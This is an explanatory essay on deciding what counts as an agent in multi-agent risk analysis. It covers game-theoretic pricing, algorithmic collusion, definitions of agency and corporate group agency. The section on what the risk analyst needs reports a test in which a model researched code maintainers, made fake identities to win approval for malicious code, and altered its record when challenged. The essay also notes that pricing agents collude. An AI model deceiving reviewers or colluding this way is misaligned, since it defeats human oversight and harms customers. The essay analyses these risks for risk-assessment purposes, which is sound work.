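# Classifying people, organisations and software as agents in multi-agent risk analysis

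## Who acts in a multi-agent risk analysis

Multi-agent risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong when several decision-makers, called agents, affect one another. It combines risk analysis, which engineers use to assess hazards such as dams and nuclear reactors, with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent is roughly anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. This description fits a shopkeeper, and arguably also a supermarket chain or a program that sets prices. Software agents have become much more common. An AI agent is software that takes actions towards a goal with some independence, today usually with a large language model (the type of program behind ChatGPT) at its core.

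### Risk from nature and risk from other agents

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk by the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad are the consequences? Each scenario, or possible course of events, gets a line in a table with its probability and damage. The whole table is the risk, written R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its damage. Paté-Cornell was still using this form of definition in a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million and a certain loss of €1,000 give the same product, but few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick also suggested a last line in the table for scenarios that nobody has thought of, with its own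 probability.

Probability in this scheme measures what somebody knows, so the risk depends on who is assessing it. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with a case from Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Reaching into the box was very risky, but the man would have said that it was not. Kaplan and Garrick do not dwell on the fact that people put the snake there deliberately, and presumably chose the mailbox because the man would open it.

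For a shopkeeper who sells coffee, one risk is that a frost ruins the harvest and pushes up the price of beans. The shopkeeper can estimate the chance of frost from weather records, and the shop's prices don't affect it. A rival seller poses a different kind of risk, because the rival's price tomorrow depends on the shopkeeper's price today.

A small invented market makes this exact. The shopkeeper has one rival, an online seller whose prices are set by software. A large wholesaler supplies both at €6 a bag. Every day 100 customers buy one bag each from whichever seller is cheaper, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. To keep the arithmetic short, each seller can charge only €10 or €9. Their daily profits are then:

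| | Online seller charges €10 | Online seller charges €9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper charges €10 | €200 each | shopkeeper €0, online seller €300 |
| Shopkeeper charges €9 | shopkeeper €300, online seller €0 | €150 each |

Each agent's goal here is profit. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the pricing software's principal is the online seller. An agent's goal can differ from its principal's. If the online seller wants profit but has set the software to maximise sales, the software will pursue sales. An agent's best reply is the action that serves its goals best, given what it expects the others to do. If the shopkeeper expects the software to charge €10, the best reply is €9, which brings €300 instead of €200. If the shopkeeper expects €9, the best reply is again €9, which brings €150 instead of nothing. The same holds for the software, so both charge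 €9, and neither can gain by changing its price alone. This is an equilibrium, a set of actions in which each is a best reply to the others. Both sellers would have earned more at €10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how interacting rational players produce outcomes like this, which perhaps none of them intended.

If the sellers compete every day, €10 is also an equilibrium for those who look more than a few days ahead, and they can reach it without communicating. The software checks the shop's price every few minutes and matches any cut, so a shopkeeper who drops to €9 gains almost nothing before the software follows, and then earns €150 a day instead of €200. The software does no better by cutting first, provided that the shopkeeper matches the cut the next morning and keeps the price down. The cut brings in an extra €100 on the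 first day but costs €50 on every later day, so by the fourth day it has lost money overall.

The wholesaler's price can also determine whether sellers keep their prices high. At a wholesale price of €8.50, undercutting a rival who charges €10 earns a seller only €50 (100 bags at 50 cents profit each), while matching the rival earns €75. The high price is then an equilibrium even for sellers who consider only today's profit.

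For the town's coffee drinkers, "both sellers stay at €10" is a scenario in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, with a damage of €100 a day. Past coffee prices don't directly give its probability, which depends on how fast the software reacts, what the wholesaler charges, and what each seller believes about the other. Publishing the analysis may also change the probability, unlike publishing a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather. For example, an announcement that the competition authority is watching the coffee trade could lower the price.

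Something close to this happened in Germany, where petrol stations began in 2017 to adopt software that adjusts prices in response to competitors' prices and other data (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). Economists found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude.

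### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures that can occur among several agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Their taxonomy appears in a February 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of moving right to make way for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed twice. Because the researchers chose conflicting rules, the figure is little evidence of how often such conflicts would occur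 on real roads. The experiment does show that two drivers can each be competent under their own country's rules and still block an emergency vehicle when they drive together.

Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but who could all gain by cooperating. The term is broader here than in ordinary use and covers any outcome where one agent could be made better off without making another worse off, so it includes overfishing as well as war. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced prevented the resource's collapse in only 54% of runs.

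Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as in a market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) gives a simple example of how it can arise. One firm's AI agent raises a price by a dollar, another firm's agent matches the rise instead of undercutting it, and both plan to continue. Neither firm told its agent to collude, and the agents sent each other no messages.

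An analyst has to decide whose losses count as harm before using the taxonomy to classify a failure, because goals alone do not settle which failure has occurred. In the coffee market, both sellers charging €9 is a conflict from their point of view, since both would earn more at €10. For the town, €9 is the result of normal competition, and both sellers charging €10 is the failure.

Besides the failure modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can bring on a failure largely regardless of what the agents' goals are:

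- information asymmetries: one agent knows something that others need, like the seller of a used car who knows its faults;
- network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training, or users' choices about which agents to keep, favour bad behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
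- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises and so miss bargains that would help them all;
- emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security: a system of many agents gives attackers new methods and new weak points.

The factors overlap, and the authors do not claim that the list is complete.

### Agents that differ, and agents that blunder

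Hammond and colleagues remark briefly that the seven factors are "not specific to AI systems", although AI systems differ from other agents, such as humans or corporations, in ways that lead to different risks and remedies. Their taxonomy does not address the problem this raises.

Some remedies, such as deterrence, depend on the kind of agent. Armies shoot deserters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in a later version of its entry, and this makes standing and fighting each soldier's own best course. The threat works on someone who expects to be around for the penalty and cares about it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the full study that the Australian department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents have transient identities, so dismissal and liability do not deter them. A responsible party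 has to answer for each agent instead. Failures can also spread through a group of AI agents faster than a person can step in, and a single flaw may recur in every copy of the same program. Other remedies carry over from human organisations with little change: giving each role only the permissions it needs, keeping an audit trail, and never letting the same agent both start and approve an important action.

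The study and its official summary disagree about how much of this is new. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that none of the failure modes is entirely new and that AI agents make them faster, larger and harder to catch. Reid and colleagues call some of the failures "genuinely new". The dispute matters less for a risk model than it might seem, because the probabilities and damages change with the kind of agent even if every scenario in the table is an old one. The analyst therefore has to know which kind of agent is acting.

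Hammond and colleagues also remark that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with their objectives. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook. Hammond and colleagues describe this case in a footnote to their discussion of collusion, where it fits badly. Prices did rise, but it is hard to see what either seller stood to gain from a textbook at that price. A scheme that sorts failures by goals has no natural place for agents that pursue their goals badly, and Hammond and colleagues leave such cases to the risk factors.

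Competence also affects the three failure modes differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they result from what the agents are trying to do, and more capable agents will do it better.

### How common AI agents have become

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as "relatively rare". Since then, single agents have spread widely in large companies. In a survey for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Such surveys probably overstate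 use across the economy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that only 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function around the turn of 2026, though those firms employed 32% of the workforce.

Most of these agents have little autonomy. PYMNTS, a business news and research company, reported in a November 2026 study that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently.

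Companies are further behind in using groups of agents. In Deloitte's survey of more than 500 American business and IT leaders, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), just 15% of organisations had scaled up the use of several coordinated agents across departments. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that many had several agents but hardly any were deliberately connecting them. Coding was the exception, because one coding agent often hands parts of a job to others. Agents also interacted without planning by the companies, in shared documents and calendars, and consumers' own agents had begun to appear as users of company services.

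AI companies have gone much further. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, as Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reported in October 2026. Hundreds of its agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, dividing the work among themselves, and in September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematics problem. Consumers also have personal agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which can answer email and book travel. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*, a New York Times report from the same autumn, describes agents that still deal mainly with one human at a time and are only beginning to work with each other.

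So outside the laboratories, AI agents still usually deal with people or companies. A model that covers only software would miss most of these dealings, but it has to include software too, because software already acts alongside people and companies. The modeller must decide what can count as an agent, and whether a wholesaler with a thousand employees is one agent or a thousand. The modeller must also explain what changes for everyone when some agents act irrationally, as the textbook programs did, and classify a population whose agents differ in what they are, how they decide, or both.

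## What counts as an agent

In law and economics, an agent is usually someone who acts on behalf of another, as an estate agent does for a seller. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that computer scientists use the word for something that acts in its surroundings, whether or not it serves anybody. This use includes the first, because anyone who acts in another's place also acts, as Franklin and Graesser pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996). Risk analysis needs the broader use because it also has to cover those who act only for themselves, such as a burglar who works alone and reacts to a new lock.

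### Sensing, acting and having goals

The simplest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The 1995 edition defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as wheels or a printer. This covers shopkeepers and supermarket chains. But Franklin and Graesser objected that if any input counts as perception and any output as action, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig called the notion "a tool for analyzing systems" and denied that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

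Franklin and Graesser wanted to separate agents from other programs. They compared ten definitions then in use, found no general agreement, and wrote their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because it runs once and then waits until somebody starts it again, and because the payslips it prints don't normally change the data it reads next. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify.

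Franklin and Graesser require an agent to have its "own agenda", but they include goals that a designer has built in. The online coffee seller's pricing software can therefore meet this requirement even though the seller chose its goals. Whether something is an agent also depends on where it is, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something with internal states that represent how things are, internal states that represent how it would have them be, and a capacity to act on both. List (2021) restates this definition in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Their book *Group Agency* introduces the idea with a small robot on a table among some cylinders. The robot's cameras register which cylinders have fallen over, and it rolls across and sets those upright. Its record of where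 the cylinders are plays the part of belief, and its standing tendency to set them upright plays the part of desire. The robot may misjudge a position in bad light or knock a cylinder off the table. It is still an agent if it usually succeeds in normal conditions, since a definition that allowed no mistakes would exclude people too.

### Tests that use only behaviour

An analyst can open up a toy robot, but usually can't inspect the inner workings of a rival firm or a competitor's software. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion that doesn't require such inspection. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If this yields many useful predictions, the thing is an intentional system. A falling stone is not one, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path,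 whereas Newton's laws do. For Dennett, being an agent is nothing more than being predictable in this way. List treats this predictability as evidence that the thing has the right internal states, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Someone who can observe only behaviour has the same evidence on either view.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of what a system has done. One treats it as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". The other treats it as an agent that pursues a goal, with occasional wrong moves. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible rules, and M_g the same probability averaged over many possible goals. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

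P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device explanations for the movements of a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. On another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, and the odds were still nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. A goal can therefore be detectable even when the route is very inefficient. When the triangle moved randomly, the probability that it was a device was 92%, though neither explanation fitted well. These figures depend on which rules and goals the analyst includes, and this analysis included only four goals, one for each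 balloon.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent on this definition because it would change its prices if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would sit there as before if the pipe were wider. A method that looks for a goal only in what a system actually does could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because its behaviour is perfect for reducing the flow of water.

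The full test has more to it, and an imaginary mouse shows how it works:

1. Record what the mouse does now. It starts on the middle one of three squares and can try to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it lands where it intended 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Trying to go right gives a 70% chance of cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left gives 30%, so the mouse tries to go right.
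2. Change what its actions lead to, and let it learn about the change. Suppose the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time. Going left has become the 70% option, and an agent switches. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does not.
3. Check that the consequences are the reason for the switch. Put the mouse on a fixed square whatever it tries to do, so that its choice no longer matters, and move the cheese again. If its choice still changes, something other than the prospect of cheese is causing the change.
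4. Find out which consequence is the goal. Hand out the cheese without regard to where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind identifies every decision and every goal in a system, and which of them belong to the same agent. The proof assumes that all agents choose a best reply in every situation, and that the experimenter can alter each part of the system separately and make the agents aware of each change. Real agents often don't choose the best reply, and the procedure could mistake an agent that is slow to notice a change for an inanimate object. The experimenter also has to separate the events in the system from the rules that govern them. The idea works well when somebody has already divided the variables neatly in this way, as Ryan Carey commented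 under zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), the forum post that accompanied the paper.

### Can people, firms and software all be agents?

None of these definitions mentions flesh, silicon or articles of incorporation. That is the basis of an argument for using one concept for all three kinds of entity:

1. Agency is a matter of functional organisation, meaning how a system's parts work together to take in information and steer action towards goals, whatever the parts are made of.
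2. People, firms and software can all have that organisation.
3. So people, firms and software can all be agents.

List defends a version of this argument, holding that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", much as a clock can run on a spring or a battery. The argument is valid, but critics dispute both premises.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) supports the claim about functional organisation by quoting Dennett's observation that a human being is an assembly of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out agency, people would not be agents, so the common argument that software can't be an agent because its parts are mindless fails. The parts may still matter, though, because cells are alive and transistors are not.

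Enactivists think this difference is decisive. Enactivism is a school in the philosophy of mind that explains thought and action through the activity of living bodies. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three enactivist conditions for agency, for which the standard case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium makes its own membrane and chemistry, and so maintains the boundary between itself and the world (individuality). Because it can die, things can be good for it, like sugar, or bad for it, like poison (normativity). It also produces its own movement and adjusts it to suit its needs (interactional asymmetry).

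Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that current language models are not agents. A model doesn't produce or maintain itself, and it is hard to say whether the model is the program, the text it processes or the hardware it runs on. Its standards of success come from training that other people designed, and nothing happens to it if it fails. It also does nothing until prompted, though they qualify this last point by accepting that memory, planning and tools make a language model more of a source of its own behaviour. They also concede that someone who understands the mind as information processing can comfortably call language models agents.

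Other researchers have questioned how firmly the enactivist conditions exclude software. One objection to counting a language model as an agent is that it depends on machines and code it did not make. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) answers this objection as it applies to replication, arguing that people often wrongly take replication to mean building oneself from scratch without help. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats a related set of conditions (a body, participation in language, and something to lose) as features that engineers could build. It classifies today's persistent personal agents as having only participation in language. On this view, software's lack of agency results from present designs and could change.

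Much of this dispute is about which of two concepts should be called agency. Barandiaran and Almendros specifically deny that language models have *autonomous* agency, which a program doesn't need in order to steer effectively towards a goal. They also warn against dismissing the models as mere statistics, because that leads people to overlook what the models can do, including the risks. Their second condition is relevant to deterrence, which requires an agent with something to lose. A firm can go bankrupt, and it replaces staff and pays its bills partly to avoid that. In this respect it resembles the bacterium more than a chatbot does. An analyst who accepts the functional view should still ask what, if anything, is at stake for each agent.

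It is easy to accept that people can have the right organisation. Making the same claim about firms requires an argument that a firm's goals are more than a summary of its members' goals, which some philosophers deny. For software, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points to language agents, programs that wrap a language model in a routine of observing, reflecting and planning. The program gives the model a record of its beliefs and desires and prompts it for a plan based on them, which is close to how people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the agency people attribute to them. Even if a model's words correspond to things in the world, this does not establish that the model means anything by them.

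The argument can meet that objection because it doesn't need genuine mental states. It needs only states that guide action in the same way, such as a stored list of goals that reliably shapes what a program does next. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly counts AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt as if they had beliefs and goals. The argument therefore works for the functional concept of agency, though not for anyone who reserves the word for living things. It shows only that software *can* be an agent, and plenty of software, such as the payroll program, isn't one.

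### The thermostat, the firm and the savanna

A broad definition of an agent may include too much, and the thermostat is the traditional example. Franklin and Graesser reluctantly count it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are equally simple descriptions of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues exclude it because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on as the room got colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does meet the criterion.

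The same reasoning applies to much more capable machines. AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at the board game Go, contained a network that could play well just by reacting to the position on the board. Orseau and colleagues think this network strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its internal settings. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues argued that such a program is generally not an agent after training, because it can no longer adapt if its actions start to have different effects. AI agents built on language models complicate this view. Their internal settings are also fixed after training, but they can read about a change and act on it immediately.

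In the coffee market, we need to know whether the software is an agent to predict who will respond to a shock. Suppose the online seller's software only matches the shopkeeper's price, and the wholesale price rises from €6 to €9.50 a bag. If the shopkeeper charges €9, the software does too, and the online seller loses €25 a day on 50 bags. Software that set prices by expected profit would stay at €10, sell nothing and lose nothing. If the software only matches prices, the agent is the online seller together with the software, and the response comes when the owner reads the accounts, perhaps weeks later. Software that adapts by itself could respond within minutes.

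A firm passes every functional test, but it also contains other agents, so it is hard to know where to draw the boundary. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a learning program in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The program can be described in full as two agents with different goals, or more coarsely as one agent that seeks reward. Both descriptions are accurate. It is a mistake to mix them by treating the critic as the only agent and the actor as mere machinery. Anyone who did so would conclude that the program has no incentive to influence its surroundings, although it does influence them. A model of a firm could be wrong in the same way if it included the managers as agents but not the sales staff who act on their targets.

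A biome, a large ecological community such as a savanna, can look purposeful. In the dry season the grass burns, the fires kill tree seedlings, and the grass grows back from its roots. The savanna stays open, as if it burned in order to keep trees out. One can view it as sensing drought and acting through fire, and anyone who does can count it as an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition.

*Discovering Agents* counts a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. By this test, a savanna is not an agent. If a new species of tree arrived whose seeds sprouted only after a fire, burning would help the trees, but the grass would still burn every dry season and the savanna would turn into woodland. Over many generations, natural selection might produce grass that burns less, but only if the less flammable plants left more offspring, not because this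 kept the savanna open. The savanna does contain many agents, including the antelope and any rancher who sets fires to improve the grazing. List places the earth's atmosphere and volcanoes among the non-agents too, because physical causes explain them better than beliefs and desires do. In a risk model, the savanna is a hazard with a probability, like the frost that ruins the coffee harvest, while the rancher is modelled as choosing a best reply to what others do.

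### Consciousness, responsibility and legal personhood

Whether software is an agent is a separate question from whether it has feelings, deserves blame or should have rights. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition, describes this agency as functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does, not what, if anything, it experiences. List (2021) calls both companies and sophisticated AI systems agents, while regarding conscious AI as very hypothetical.

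Moral responsibility requires more than agency. List's conditions are that the agent can judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choice. A dog that steals a sausage is an agent by almost any of the definitions above, but it can't judge whether stealing is wrong. List thinks some companies meet the conditions because they have procedures for deciding what is permissible and acting on the decision.

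Legal personhood is a legal status that allows its holder to have rights and duties of its own. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes it from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby is a legal person but cannot sign a contract. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested exploring a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Treating a program as an agent in a risk model does not require taking a position on that idea, and it does not excuse the company that runs the program. The analyst needs to record legal status separately, because a fine works only on someone who can own money.

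### What the risk analyst needs to know

Risk analysts can leave much of the philosophical dispute about agency unresolved. They need to know whether treating something as goal-directed helps predict how it will respond when incentives or safeguards change. It helps predict that a burglar who finds a new lock on the front door will try the back door, but it doesn't help predict how a river will respond to a flood wall.

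A case from the UK's AI Security Institute, which Fourie recounts, shows why this matters for software. In a cybersecurity test, the institute gave a goal to Mythos 5, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic. As a safeguard, a human maintainer had to approve changes to the code. The model researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and tried to talk one of them into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. An analyst who treated the model as a faulty device would estimate the risk from how often reviewers miss bad code by accident. That estimate would be far too low for a program that was working to get the code approved. Even if the model was not an agent in the enactivist sense, the reviewer would still need to prepare for deception.

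The prediction can also reveal when a safeguard fails in a less obvious way. Systems that recommend online content may learn to push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks. An earlier analysis judged this design safe. Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if users began to react differently to recommendations. If the designers had built the user model from past clicks, as is common, its predictions would change, and so would the system's recommendations. The system would still be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, which the remedy was meant to prevent.

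Whether something counts as an agent can differ from one safeguard to the next, even for the same person. Kenton and colleagues observe that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. A warehouse worker may follow a handheld scanner's instructions all day without questioning them, yet find a way round a new rule about breaks within a week.

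## When an organisation is an agent in its own right

Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a statement like "the company expects demand to grow" is often more than shorthand for what the people in the company expect. An organisation that keeps its decisions consistent can end up with judgements that most, or even all, of its members reject.

### A decision that no director supports

Suppose that the coffee wholesaler has a board of three, which must decide whether to build a second warehouse. The directors agree that the company should build if demand will grow and the bank's loan is affordable, and not otherwise. They disagree about the facts:

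| | Demand will grow | The loan is affordable | Build the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Bruno | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's answers are consistent. Bruno, for example, expects growth but thinks the loan too expensive, so he opposes the warehouse. But the majority's answers are inconsistent. If p stands for growth, q for an affordable loan and r for building the warehouse, every director accepts that r holds exactly when p and q both do, written r ↔ (p ∧ q). Yet a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q and a majority rejects r.

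Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a paradox that legal scholars had noticed in courts, where each part of a claim can have majority support among the judges while most of them reject the claim as a whole. With these opinions, the board can't both follow the majority on every question and be consistent.

A company has to act on all three results, whereas a pollster could just publish them. Here the finance department would be arranging a loan for a building that the property department had cancelled. Pettit argues that any group that claims to have purposes will face this dilemma and has to resolve it by reasoning as a group. The dilemma can arise even when the questions come up at different meetings. The board may approve the growth forecast in January and the loan terms in March, then discover in June that these decisions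 commit it to a warehouse that most directors don't want.

A premise-based procedure restores consistency. The directors vote only on the two premises, growth and the loan, and the company draws the conclusion that follows. Both premises pass by two votes to one, so the company builds the warehouse, overruling Bruno and Clara. If the directors voted only on the warehouse, the company would not build it, but it could not give a reason that most of the board accepts.

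The company can even decide to build when all three directors think it should not. This happens if there is a third condition, that the company can get planning permission, and Ada doubts only the permission, Bruno only the loan and Clara only the growth. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the company decides to build.

List and Pettit infer from such cases that the company must have a view of its own. Nobody could work out its judgement about the warehouse by asking the directors for theirs. The company's judgement still depends on the directors, because their votes on the conditions, together with the procedure, fully determine it. List points to formal results showing that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting, because a group generally cannot stay rational if it settles each question by looking only at its members' views on that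 question.

In practice, a board might notice the clash and talk until somebody gives way, which is also reasoning as a group. The pressure on Bruno to change his mind would come from the company's other decisions, since his own opinions are consistent with each other.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents form. On Pettit's account, a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how the set could undertake anything unless it were already an agent. The puzzle seems less serious for companies, whose founders can act as individuals to write the rules and register the firm before any collective judgement is needed. It is harder to solve for a group of campaigners that gradually begins to act as one.

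### Is corporate intention only a manner of speaking?

The board example concerns judgements, but an agent must also act. The philosopher Peter French, who defended corporate agency from the late 1970s, argued that a company can act through its "internal decision structure". This consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who may decide what and who answers to whom, and a set of rules, including the company's policies, which determine which decisions count as the company's. When the wholesaler's head buyer signs a contract for beans within the limits of the job and in line with purchasing policy, it is correct to say both that the buyer signed and that the company bought beans. If the buyer takes a sack of beans home, only the buyer has acted. Even when both act, their reasons can differ. The buyer may sign the contract to earn a bonus, while the company's reason, as stated in its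 policy, is to secure supplies for the winter.

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez objected that only an organisation's members act. He argued that people carry out every corporate act with their own bodies and under their own control, and that the organisation chart is a document that some people wrote and other people follow. In his view, saying that a company intends something means only that it behaves *as if* it had an intention, much as a driver might say that an old car refuses to start. Velasquez also feared that blaming the company would let the guilty people in it escape.

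Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three ways of denying that group agents are real, and rejects them all:

- Group agents are expressive fictions if talk of a company's intentions is a metaphor. Velasquez's "as if" comes closest to this.
- They are pragmatic fictions if the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals, such as the owner or the board.
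- They are theoretical fictions if a good theory of society could do without them.

The board with three conditions is awkward for the pragmatic view, because no director has the judgement on which the company acts. Velasquez could reply that the directors all accepted the procedure, so the decision is just the result of three people following a rule. That is true, and part of the disagreement is whether a judgement reached this way should be called the company's.

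List answers the charge that organisational agency is a theoretical fiction by arguing that if something's behaviour can't be explained without ascribing a property to it, there is provisional justification for believing that it has the property. Explaining the behaviour of certain organisations requires treating them as agents, so there is provisional justification for believing that they are agents. People accept gravity and electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. Economists model firms, and scholars of international relations model states, with the tools they use for rational individuals. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

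Moen (2023) disputes this realism in *Groups as fictional agents*. In another paper, Moen accepts that it may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do, but denies that ascribing agency to them helps predict or explain their behaviour. Moen argues that List and Pettit have not taken enough account of how members act strategically towards one another.

For example, on the original board with its two conditions, Bruno believes that demand will grow but doesn't want the warehouse. If he votes "no" on growth, that premise fails by two votes to one, and the company doesn't build. Clara can also block the warehouse by voting "no" on the loan. If both care only about the outcome, neither loses anything by misreporting, and the premise-based procedure produces the same decision as a plain vote on the warehouse. To predict this, an observer needs to know what Bruno and Clara want,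 and a theory about what the company believes doesn't help.

Moen's objection is strong when an observer can see inside the organisation and its members care more about outcomes than about giving honest answers. It is weaker for an outsider. The shopkeeper who buys from the wholesaler has never heard of Bruno, but can still predict fairly well that the wholesaler will raise its price when beans become more expensive. List also notes that a group can be an agent even if its members disagree deeply or struggle for power, as long as explaining what the group does overall requires treating it as an agent.

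List answers Velasquez's worry about guilty individuals more directly. He grants that a group cannot act unless some of its members do, but denies that their contributions always make them responsible for the whole. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In such cases List would hold the company itself responsible and penalise it through its assets or its licence to operate. Managers who knowingly carried out a harmful decision, directors who authorised it and founders who designed the structure could still be held responsible for their own parts. Blame aside, the case matters to a risk analyst because replacing one careless officer would have left the company's safety procedures as bad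 as before.

### Firms, states, crowds, markets and generations

Pettit's account suggests three tests for whether a collection of people is an agent. It must have a way to form judgements and goals, it must have a way to restore consistency when these conflict, and it must act on the result.

| | How it forms a view | What happens when its views conflict | A group agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | managers and directors decide under set rules | somebody has to reconcile them before the firm can act | yes |
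| State | parliament, cabinet and courts decide | budgets and court rulings force a choice, often slowly | yes, though less tightly unified |
| Crowd | it has no procedure | nothing has to happen | no |
| Market | prices result from separate trades | traders may profit from the difference | no |
| Generation | pollsters add up individual answers | nothing has to happen | no |

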